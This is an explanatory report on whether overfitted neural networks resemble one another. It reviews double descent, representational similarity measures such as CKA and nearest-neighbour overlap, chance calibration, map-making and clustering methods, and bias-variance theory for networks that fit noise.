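# Do overfitted neural networks resemble one another? Evidence from representations, predictions and theory

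## What it would mean for overfitted networks to be alike

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the known answers on a set of examples, the training set. The network is meant to give good answers on other examples too, so researchers also test it on examples kept out of training. The training error is the share of wrong answers on the training set, the test error is the share on the held-out examples, and the generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. An overfitted network has a large gap because its weights encode details of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Overfitting is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed threshold for a large gap.

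Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several network designs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They left out data augmentation and weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting. Inception, a design made for images, classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly, a gap of about 14 percentage points. A plainer design, a perceptron with three layers of 512 units, also got 100% of the training images right but only 52.39% of the test images, so it was badly overfitted, with a gap of about 48 points.

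Suppose someone trains fifty such perceptrons, each from a different random starting point. All fifty will get nearly half of the test images wrong. They might get the same images wrong, for the same reasons and with similar internals, or each might go wrong in its own way.

### Exact fits and double descent

Zhang and colleagues also replaced every training label with a random one and trained Inception again with the same settings. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing yields with ten classes. In this report, a "memorizing network" is a network trained on random labels. The experiment ruled out the simple explanation that the first Inception network did well because it lacked the capacity to memorize.

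A model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well, although an old textbook rule treats zero training error as a sign of overfitting. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with a polynomial, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, with powers up to 150 and a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power j. If the data lie on a straight line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line, and the polynomial predicts well. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers and still passes through every point. An exact fit that does little harm is usually called benign overfitting. The name is misleading here, since such a network can have a modest gap, in which case it is not overfitted in the sense used above.

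Models just large enough to memorize their training data can perform worse on new data than either smaller or larger models. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, using a simple model that computes N fixed random features of an image and learns only how to weight them. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. As they added features, the test error first fell, then climbed to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit all the digits and its predictions were useless. With still more features, the test error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This pattern of falling, rising and falling error is called double descent, and the ratio of data to model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible is called the interpolation threshold.

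The explanation depends on how many exact fits are available. At the threshold, the model has no choice among exact fits, so features barely related to the data must make up the remaining error, which requires enormous coefficients. Past the threshold, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest coefficients, which is smoother. In a toy case with ten data points, the size of the coefficient vector was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

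In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same peak in ordinary image networks and translation models, and found that it can also appear during a single training run. Wrong labels in the training data, known as label noise, sharpen the peak, though it appeared without any added noise on the hundred-class image collection CIFAR-100. Their informal explanation is that at the threshold there is "effectively only one model" that fits the data, and that this model is very sensitive to noise. They consider this explanation justified for linear models and a plausible guess for deep ones. There was still no complete theory in 2026, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

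Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that ordinary regularization and early stopping tend to remove the peak, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The peak may therefore be uncommon in practice, and findings made at the threshold concern one special kind of overfitted network. Other networks overfit for more ordinary reasons, such as too little data or, like the perceptron above, a design ill suited to the task.

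### Weights, activations and predictions

Whether two networks are alike depends on what we compare. The perceptron has 1,735,178 weights, which together define a point in weight space. We can also run the 10,000 test images through it and record the activations of one hidden layer of 512 units. The resulting 10,000 by 512 table is the layer's representation of those images. Or we can record only the final output, ten class probabilities per image, which defines a point in prediction space.

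Two networks can be alike under one of these descriptions and different under another. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. Two networks can also make the same predictions through different activations. Comparing predicted labels requires images from outside the training set, because every network with 100% training accuracy, overfitted or not, gives the same labels on the training images.

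### Four possible answers

If the networks that generalize well are a cluster of points around a centre g, the overfitted networks could form a separate region away from g, surround the good networks in all directions, or split into groups by architecture or training recipe, with perceptrons in one place and image networks in another. There could also be no structure, in which case knowing that a network is overfitted would not help to locate it. This last possibility remains open for representations, but it can't be strictly true in prediction space. The perceptron and the Inception network above must give different labels to at least a third of the test images, because their error rates differ by that much.

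Real collections may well mix these patterns, and a little algebra shows how. Write the position of overfitted network i as

xᵢ = g + s + eᵢ

where s is the shared offset, the part of the departure from g that all the overfitted networks have in common, and eᵢ is the scatter, the part that belongs to network i alone and averages out to zero over the group. Let S be the length of s and E the typical length of eᵢ. In a large group, the squared distance from an overfitted network to g is then S² + E² on average, and the squared distance between two overfitted networks is 2E². They lie closer to one another than to the centre of the good networks only when E is smaller than S. Take S = 3 and E = 4: each overfitted network lies 5 units from g and about 5.7 from its fellows. Someone who looked only at the distances between pairs would call them scattered, although every one of them has moved in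 the same direction by 3 units.

### Overfitted, memorizing, undertrained and failed networks

Much of the evidence that people bring to this question concerns networks that are poor for some other reason than overfitting.

| Kind of network | Training labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | True, perhaps with some noise | Low | Much higher than training error |
| Memorizing | Random | Low | Chance level |
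| Undertrained | True | High | High, close to training error |
| Failed | Any | Near chance | Near chance |

A memorizing network has the largest possible gap between training and test accuracy, but its training data contained no pattern to learn. The overfitted perceptron still classifies half of the test images correctly, five times the chance rate, so much of what it learned applies beyond its training data. An undertrained network has hardly any gap because its training stopped before it fitted anything closely. A failed network never manages to fit its training data, as happened when Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image network, on random labels with weight decay.

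If a collection of "bad" networks mixes overfitted ones with barely trained ones, it can contain a cluster that has nothing to do with overfitting. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a similarity score whose maximum is 1. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against one another, while trained models scored 0.612. The untrained models are alike because they share a design, and networks that have barely changed from their starting weights may well be close together for the same reason.

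### The case for scatter

Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* opens with the remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Jared Diamond turned this into a principle in 1997 to explain why people have domesticated so few animals. Among other things, a species must have a suitable diet, grow fast enough, breed in captivity and have a manageable temperament. Missing any one condition rules it out, so there are many more ways to fail than to succeed.

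Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) applied the principle to neural networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They compared an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internals, with a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run yields something different. To test these, they joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable layer and measured how much accuracy the hybrid lost. The loss was at most about 3 percentage points for networks that differed only in their random start. Networks trained on sets with no images in common also worked well when joined.

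That supports the half of Tolstoy's sentence about happy families. The closest evidence on unhappy ones comes from an experiment with label noise. Bansal and colleagues trained networks with 10%, 50% or 100% random labels and joined their lower layers to the upper part of a network trained on correct labels. At 10% and 50%, the first half of the noisy network's layers worked as well as the correctly trained network's own. So the damage at 50% noise is mostly in the later layers. But the experiment never paired two noisy networks, so it doesn't show whether the later layers go wrong in the same way each time.

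A second argument for scatter concerns the number of possible solutions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reason that each additional task a network must perform rules out some of the representations it could use, so networks competent at many tasks have few options left. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had called this the contravariance principle, meaning that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of it in *Contravariance Theory*. If two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without unnecessary units, and their last layers match up to a linear transformation, then their earlier layers also match, down to the individual units. An overfitted network hardly meets this condition, since it uses part of its capacity to store details the task does not require. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect overfitted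 networks to be alike, though it does not prove that they differ.

The counting argument also has an awkward consequence at the interpolation threshold. Fitting every training example exactly is itself a demanding task, and at the threshold only one solution of the linear model does it. Every run on the same data therefore ends at the same, very bad, predictor, but changing a few labels changes that predictor greatly. The linear model thus predicts that networks at the threshold will be identical if they share training data and vary widely if they don't.

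Deep networks do not follow the first half of that prediction. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of a network from different random starts on the same data, and repeated this over a range of widths. They measured how well an image's nearest neighbours in one copy's representation predict its neighbours in another's. With noisy labels, the copies became less predictive of one another just as they began to overfit, then more predictive again past the peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that combining several networks into an ensemble helped significantly near the threshold, which also suggests that the networks differ there, because an ensemble helps only if its members make different errors. These are small image classifiers whose overfitting comes largely from label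 noise, but they are overfitted in the proper sense, and on this evidence they differ from one another.

### The case for a shared region

Counting the ways a network could go wrong reveals little about how trained networks do go wrong, because training makes some of those ways more likely than others. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared pairs of image networks trained from different random starts. Nearly all of their eventual similarity was present after the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the shared images and architecture, and count it as evidence against contravariance. A network that overfits later has been through the same first pass and presumably keeps much of that similarity. But networks that generalize well go through it too, so this shared influence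 cannot make the overfitted ones a distinct group.

For overfitted networks to be alike, something must make them differ from good networks in the same way, and the obvious candidate is the training set. Suppose that, by chance, most of the ships in it are under grey skies. Any network trained on that set can lower its training error by treating grey sky as a sign of a ship, and networks that do this will tend to misjudge the same test images. The training method makes it more likely that many will. Gradient-based training tends to pick up patterns shared by many examples before it memorizes single ones, as the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains. Networks also fit their training examples in much the same order, an earlier finding that *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) discusses. If a network learns an easy false cue in one run, networks in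 most other runs should therefore learn it too.

If this is right, the shared offset comes from the training sample. A new sample might show ships under blue skies instead of grey and contain a different accidental pattern. Networks trained on different samples would then not share the offset, unless both samples came from a source with the same bias.

Poor networks could also appear similar because of the inputs used to compare them. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. They classed models as weak if their prediction error was large, regardless of the gap between training and test error. On structures like those in the training data, weak models' representations differed from those of strong models and from each other. On very different structures,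 nearly all the models, including the strong ones, had similar representations that carried little information. The researchers expect an overfitted model to align poorly with good ones and use this as a diagnostic rule, but they did not test it on networks known to be overfitted.

Wrong labels allow a more direct check on the idea of a common push, since every network trained on the same noisy data has the same wrong answers to fit. In the widest networks that Umar and colleagues trained, the hidden layers of different copies became almost interchangeable, but their final outputs, just before conversion to probabilities, still differed on test images, and differed more when more labels were wrong. This doesn't rule out a common push, because the measure compares only two networks at a time. As the case of S = 3 and E = 4 shows, the distance between each pair can be large even when all the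 networks share an offset.

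## How the distance between networks is measured and mapped

Any claim that overfitted networks lie close together requires a way to measure the distance between two networks. Distance in prediction space is easy to measure because a given output means "cat" in every network trained on the same list of classes. One can count the images that two networks label differently, or compare their class probabilities on each image. Hidden units are harder to compare because they have no such shared meaning. Unit 17 may respond to fur in one network and to blue backgrounds in another, and the two layers may have different numbers of units.

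Suppose a layer of two units responds to three images with the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so its activations are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Compared unit by unit, the networks differ on two of the three images, although both can compute the same function. Rotating the whole layer, which mixes the units, also need not change the function, because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation.

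Neither operation changes the distances among the images, so most measures compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures by their invariances, which are the changes to a representation that leave the score the same. A measure with too few invariances separates equivalent networks, and one with too many misses differences between networks.

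### Three measures

Let X and Y be the representations of two networks' layers on the same n inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Subtract the mean from every column. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. The procedure then finds the best pair among the sums uncorrelated with the first, which gives ρ₂, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. A plain average of these correlations counts directions in which the layer barely varies as heavily as the main ones, so Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced projection weighting:

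d(X, Y) = 1 − Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's columns, scaled to length 1; zⱼ is the column of X for unit j; and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. A direction that accounts for much of the layer's activity gets a large weight. Because the weights come from X alone, swapping the two networks can change the result.

Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either layer. Simon Kornblith and colleagues objected in 2019 that this is too permissive, as the survey recounts. When a layer has more units than there are inputs, almost any two representations count as equivalent. A comparison of two 512-unit layers on 400 images would give ρᵢ = 1 throughout, whatever the networks had learned, provided the 400 rows are linearly independent. Projection weighting does not help, since a weighted average of ones is still one. It does give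 up some of the invariance, because rotating X changes the weights. (The survey's overview also lists the weighted measure as sensitive to the order of the units, but reordering them only rearranges the terms of the sum.)

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For each network it starts from the n by n table K = XXᵀ, which holds the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Once the row and column means are gone,

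CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between two long lists of numbers. It stays the same when someone reorders, rotates, shifts or uniformly rescales a representation, but not when a linear map stretches some directions more than others. Two relatives of CKA come up below. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two networks' tables of distances between inputs, and Procrustes analysis rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures what mismatch is left.

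A nearest-neighbour measure uses less of the geometry. For each input i, let N(i) be the k inputs with the most similar activations. The mutual overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

mKNN = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

If the lists hold ten neighbours each and share six, the overlap is 0.6. The Jaccard version divides the six shared neighbours by the 14 inputs that appear on either list, which gives 0.43. Both versions depend only on the order of the distances from each input. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching all distances nonlinearly while keeping their order leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can lower CKA. Two groups of networks could therefore look distinct under CKA and identical under mKNN even if both calculations are correct.

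### How the measures fare on known cases

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, and one of its six tests comes close to the question of overfitting. They trained groups of five networks on the same inputs, one group with correct labels, one with random labels and in some cases others with a mixture. They then checked whether each measure showed networks from the same group to be more similar than networks from different groups. A measure scores 1 if it ranks every within-group pair as more similar than every between-group pair.

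| Measure | ResNet18 (photographs) | BERT (film reviews) | GraphSAGE (graph data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Jaccard neighbour overlap | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The test assumes that memorizing networks resemble one another. This held for the ResNet18 image networks under CKA, since a score of 1.00 requires the memorizing networks to be more similar to each other than to networks of any other group. For the language model BERT, a low score could mean either that the measure is poor or that the memorizing networks do not resemble one another, and the benchmark results don't show which.

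No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on vision models and eleventh on graph networks. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in how they preprocess the representations scored 0.49 and 0.86 on BERT in the label test. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which ran newer measures on the same benchmark, still calls performance "very task-dependent". Distances between representations also correlated only weakly with differences in output. Among ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed, the rank correlation was 0.30 for CKA and 0.36 for the Jaccard measure.

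Measures also differ in how sharply they divide the same collection of networks. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well each measure recovers families defined by architecture and training method, using 35 image models pretrained on the same photographs. Their index d′ is the gap between average within-family and average between-family similarity, divided by the typical spread. The d′ was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA and 3.59 for soft matching, which pairs up individual units. It was lower for measures that predict one network's activations from another's with an unrestricted linear map. On the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance to its own family with its distance to another, RSA reached 0.56 and soft matching 0.30. If the perceptrons in a collection overfit and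 the convolutional networks do not, RSA or CKA would probably separate the two groups because of architecture alone, and the split could be mistaken for an effect of overfitting.

These scores can miss real differences between networks. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits, 20 ordinary ones and 20 with an extra training term that made units specialize in one digit each. Both kinds classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. Their average CKA when compared with ordinary networks was also the same, at 0.976, and their RSA and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly. But on heavily blurred digits the ordinary networks got 31.8% right and the specialized ones 28.2%. The gap is small, but a study of overfitting would want a measure that detects differences in performance on unfamiliar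 inputs.

Equally useful networks can also score as different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a layer of four units that encodes directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferences by an angle φ loses no information, since a suitable readout can still recover every direction. But the inner product between the responses to north and east is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 at φ = 0 and 0.5 at φ = 45°. Computing CKA between these two versions on the four compass points gives 0.82 rather than 1. Some of the distance measured between two overfitted networks may likewise come from differences that don't affect what a readout can recover.

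### Similarity by chance

Even unrelated layers have a CKA above 0. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of units and n the number of inputs. If activations are independent and normally distributed, the chance score is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated 512-unit layers would score about 0.05 on 10,000 images and about 0.5 on 500. Real layers concentrate their activity in fewer directions, which lowers the chance score. The neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, and does not depend on the layer's width. It is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

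Researchers often don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. This common shortcut inflates the scores further, because the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. The inflation is worse for deeper networks, which have more pairs of layers.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the activations for a cat might be paired with those for a truck, and compute the score again. They repeat this 200 times in their simulations and take as threshold τ a value that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

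s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.58 if the threshold is 0.05, but only 0.18 if the threshold is 0.51. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the maximum also has to be taken over the same layers for each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal by Huh and colleagues that more capable models converge on a common representation. Before calibration, the similarity between vision and language models rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 under CKA. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, but under mKNN the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

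Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of this claim. When similarity is taken as the maximum over layers, its chance level rises with the number of directions a representation effectively uses, so calibration can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from properties of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the global geometry converges.

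When overfitted and good networks have the same architecture, their width and depth are equal and don't bias the comparison, but the effective number of directions in their activity may differ. If overfitted networks spread their activity over more directions than good ones, chance alone would raise the CKA between two overfitted networks and make them look like a group. Calibrating the CKA for each pair at a fixed layer would guard against this.

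Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs, n. When the number of neighbours, k, is fixed at ten, a larger set of inputs brings the ten nearest ones closer. Matching them across two networks then depends on finer distinctions, so the overlap tends to fall. In several of Shi and colleagues' tests, the overlap stayed almost stable when k grew in proportion to n. With k fixed, an overlap of 0.2 on 1,000 images may therefore indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.1 on 10,000.

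### Training images, test images and selected images

For overfitted networks, the most important choice of inputs is between training and test images. A map based on the labels that networks give to training images would put every network with 100% training accuracy at the same point. On test images, two perceptrons like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, each wrong 47.6% of the time, could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 95% of the labels. The contrast is less extreme for hidden layers, but the last one has to separate training images of different classes in both overfitted and good networks, so all of them probably look more similar on training images than on new ones.

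Even among new inputs, the choice of inputs can change the result by more than the effect being studied. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured this for speech, where phoneticians know how vowels should be arranged because the vowels' acoustic properties can be measured from recordings. Pretrained speech models matched that arrangement better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, shifted this advantage by 0.146 on average. Going from five vowels to 28 shifted it by only 0.005, so adding more inputs of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

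Language models show a similar dependence. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 of them and found CKA values between 0.106 and 0.92 on general text, with the lowest between two sizes of Gemma 3. The values on school mathematics problems agreed relatively poorly with those on general text. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that, on ImageNet, measures of global geometry gave two networks' representations higher similarity scores for images on which the networks' predictions disagreed than for images on which they agreed. High CKA on misclassified images is therefore poor evidence that two networks make the same mistakes.

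Picking the inputs after looking at the errors can also create a false cluster. If ten networks guess between two labels independently of one another, any two agree on about half of the images. But on the images that at least eight of the ten got wrong, any two agree about 68% of the time, so all ten appear to tend towards the same errors. Researchers can avoid this by picking "hard" images with one set of networks and comparing a different set on them.

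### How much of the departure is shared

With trustworthy distances in hand, one can work back to S and E, the lengths of the shared offset and the scatter in xᵢ = g + s + eᵢ. Suppose the good networks lie 0.1 apart. Each then departs from their centre g by a small part of its own with a squared length of 0.005, since two such parts at right angles give 0.1² = 0.01. If all the parts are at right angles to one another,

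(distance between two overfitted networks)² = 2E²

(distance between an overfitted and a good network)² = S² + E² + 0.005

Two measured distances are enough to solve for S² and E². The last column gives S² as a share of S² + E², the squared departure from g.

| Overfitted to overfitted | Overfitted to good | E² | S² | Share of departure in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.335 | 94% |
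| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 49% |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.180 | 0.000 | none |

In the middle row, the overfitted networks are as far from each other as from the good ones. About half of their squared departure from the good networks is common to all of them, though the row is easy to mistake for pure scatter. With pure scatter, the overfitted networks would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the good ones.

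Assuming right angles simplifies the calculation, but in large groups S² equals the mean squared distance between the groups minus half the mean squared distance within each group, whatever the angles. S² also depends on how the groups are chosen. If all the overfitted networks are perceptrons and all the good ones are convolutional, the offset includes the difference in architecture.

The sum requires Euclidean distances, which obey Pythagoras' theorem. CKA is a cosine, so the squared Euclidean distance between two networks' normalized tables is 2 − 2·CKA. The commonly used 1 − CKA is half of this squared distance, so squaring it again gives the wrong answer. If the figures in the bottom row, and the 0.1 between good networks, were values of 1 − CKA, the shared part would be 21% rather than none. The share of images with different labels and 1 − mKNN are also squared distances, up to a constant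 factor. Projection-weighted CCA is not even symmetric, so for distances of that kind the sum gives a rough indication at best.

### From distances to a map

A hundred networks have 4,950 pairwise distances, too many to take in from a table. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) draws each network as a point on a page so that the distances between points match the measured ones as closely as possible. Classical MDS finds the directions along which the points vary most and keeps the first two.

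A two-dimensional map can lose much of the information about distances. Fifty points that are all 0.6 apart need 49 dimensions. In the middle row of the table, which has 50 good and 50 overfitted networks, the offset is common to all 50 overfitted networks, so it makes up the first axis, and the two groups appear about 0.42 apart. The scatter is spread over 49 equally strong directions, and a two-dimensional map can show only one of these alongside the offset. Overfitted networks that are 0.6 apart therefore typically appear less than 0.1 apart. The map shows two compact clusters, correctly indicating that the overfitted networks have moved in a common direction but making them look much closer together than they are.

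*UMAP* (2018) introduced a popular alternative of the same name, which first links each point to its k nearest neighbours. A neighbour at distance d gets a link of weight exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σ is set separately for each point so that its weights add up to log₂ k. The algorithm then arranges the points on the page by making linked points attract one another and others repel. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. In the top row of the table, the overfitted networks are twice as far apart as the good ones, but the links within both groups have the same weights. The tightness of a group on a UMAP map is therefore weak evidence of how alike its members are.

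The neighbour count k also matters. In the UMAP paper's test on points spread at random through a cube, small values of k produced structure that was not in the data. The paper advises caution with fewer than 500 points, and collections of networks are often much smaller, such as the 35 models of Wu and colleagues.

Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, designed PHATE to keep more of the large-scale arrangement. It uses a random walk between points that favours short hops. In the basic form given in *Archetypal Analysis and DEA Model, Their Application on Financial Data*, the probability of a hop from x to y is proportional to exp(−‖x − y‖²/ε), where ε controls how far hops tend to reach. PHATE adapts ε to the density of points around each point. For each starting point, it calculates the probabilities of ending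 at every point after a number of hops. It then takes the logarithms of these probabilities and applies MDS to the distances between them. Points joined by a chain of intermediate points end up along a common path, which suits gradual processes such as training. But the offset calculation does not apply to distances on the resulting map, because they represent differences between random walks, and a longer walk can blur small groups into large ones.

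Researchers often use density clustering methods such as DBSCAN to decide whether a map or a table of distances contains clusters. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of points. In the variant that *Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies* (2017) describes, a core point has at least the minimum number of points within ε. Core points form a cluster if they are linked, directly or through other core points, by distances of at most ε. Every other point is called "noise", which means only that it belongs to no cluster and is unrelated to label noise.

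HDBSCAN removes the need to pick a radius. It replaces the distance between two points with their mutual reachability distance, which *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) defines as

max{core(x), core(y), d(x, y)}

where core(x) is the distance from x to its m-th nearest neighbour, m being the minimum number of points. This pushes isolated points further from everything else. The algorithm then lowers the radius step by step and, as *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) explains, selects clusters that persist over many distance scales. Points that split off in groups too small to count as a cluster become noise.

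Both methods look for groups whose members are close together, so they can miss a shared offset. With a radius of 0.3 and a minimum of five points, DBSCAN finds two clusters in the top row of the table. In the middle row it finds the good networks but labels all 50 overfitted ones as noise, even though they share half of their departure. Changing the radius doesn't help, because the overfitted networks remain noise below 0.6 and merge with the good ones from 0.6 upwards. HDBSCAN has the same problem because every mutual reachability distance involving an overfitted network is 0.6. Running DBSCAN on the MDS picture instead, with the same radius, puts nearly all of the overfitted networks in a cluster of their own.

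## What theory predicts for networks that fit noise

Linear regression is the simplest model that can overfit. It predicts the label of an input x as w·x, a weighted sum of the d numbers in x. When there are fewer training examples than weights, infinitely many weight vectors w fit the training labels exactly, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns.

Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to w. A run that starts from w = 0 therefore ends at w = Xᵀa, where X has one training input per row and a has one coefficient per example. To fit the training labels y exactly, a must satisfy XXᵀa = y, which has only one solution if the training inputs are linearly independent. The resulting w is called the minimum-norm solution because it is the shortest vector that fits the data. All models overfitted to the same data from a zero start are thus identical.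 Models with random starts differ only in the part of their starting weights that lies at right angles to every training input, because training never changes that part.

Models overfitted to different data differ. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁, so the true weights are w* = (2, 0). Someone trains a model on the single example (1, 1), whose label is 2. The model's weights w start at zero, move along the direction (1, 1) and stop at (1, 1). A second model, trained the same way on (1, −1), whose label is also 2, ends at w = (1, −1). Both labels are correct and both models fit their data perfectly, but each predicts 0 for the other's training example, where the right answer is 2.

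The two models' weights differ from the true weights by (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The average of these errors, (−1, 0), is a shared offset, and the remainders, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are scatter. So both models give the first weight half its true size, although their training sets do not overlap.

This holds more generally. Suppose the inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers, and let α = n/d be the number of training examples per weight, with α below 1. Without label noise, the minimum-norm solution is the part of w* that lies in the directions the training inputs cover. Its average over many training sets is αw*, so the models share an offset of −(1 − α)w* from w*. A single model's squared distance from w* is (1 − α)|w*|² on average. The shared offset accounts for (1 − α)²|w*|² of this, a fraction of 1 − α, or half when there are half as many examples as weights. The offset arises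 because a minimum-norm model predicts values too close to zero wherever it lacks data, not because of an accidental pattern like the grey skies above.

### Data, label noise and random starts

A neural network also starts from random weights, which gives networks with the same training data another reason to differ. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, worked out how much each source of randomness contributes in the random-features model, the kind that Belkin and colleagues trained on handwritten digits:

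f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(θᵢ·x / √D)

Here the θᵢ are the fixed random weights, the aᵢ are the P trained coefficients, D is the input dimension, and σ sets negative values to zero. The model imitates "lazy" training, in which a network's weights barely move from their starting values. Drawing new θᵢ corresponds to restarting training with another random seed.

The labels in this analysis follow a linear rule plus random noise. The expected squared test error then splits into four parts:

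test error = bias + sampling variance + initialization variance + noise variance

The bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over training inputs, label noise and initializations. The sampling variance measures how much the predictions, averaged over label noise and initializations, vary with the training inputs. The initialization variance measures how much the predictions, averaged over label noise, vary with the initialization when the inputs are fixed. The noise variance measures how much the predictions vary with the label noise when the inputs and initialization are fixed.

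With almost no penalty on the coefficients, the noise and initialization variances both grow without limit as the width P approaches the number of training examples N, then fall as P increases further. The bias and the sampling variance stay finite, and are constant once P exceeds N. The initialization variance eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to P, but some of the noise variance remains however wide the model is.

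d'Ascoli and colleagues explain the peak by two things that the model must fit with no capacity to spare. One is the noise in the labels. The other is the part of the labels that its nonlinear features can't express, which acts like noise and changes with every draw of features. Additional features spread both over more coefficients and average them out. The formulas come from the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics, and they matched simulations with 200-dimensional inputs.

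There is a difficulty with splits of this kind, since the share assigned to each source depends on the order of averaging. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, showed that one order blames the peak on the random start and the opposite order blames it on the training sample. They replaced both with a symmetric split:

variance = V_start + V_data + V_both

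V_start is the variation between starts after averaging over training sets, and V_data is the variation between training sets after averaging over starts. V_both is the variation due to the combination of start and training set, beyond what each contributes alone. Adlam and Pennington proved that only V_both diverges at the threshold. It diverges even with perfect labels, though label noise makes the divergence worse.

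This split translates directly into the offset and scatter of a group of networks, if the true function stands in for the centre g of the good ones:

| Networks in the group | Shared offset, S² | Scatter, E² |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different starts | bias + V_data | V_start + V_both |
| Different data, same start | bias + V_start | V_data + V_both |
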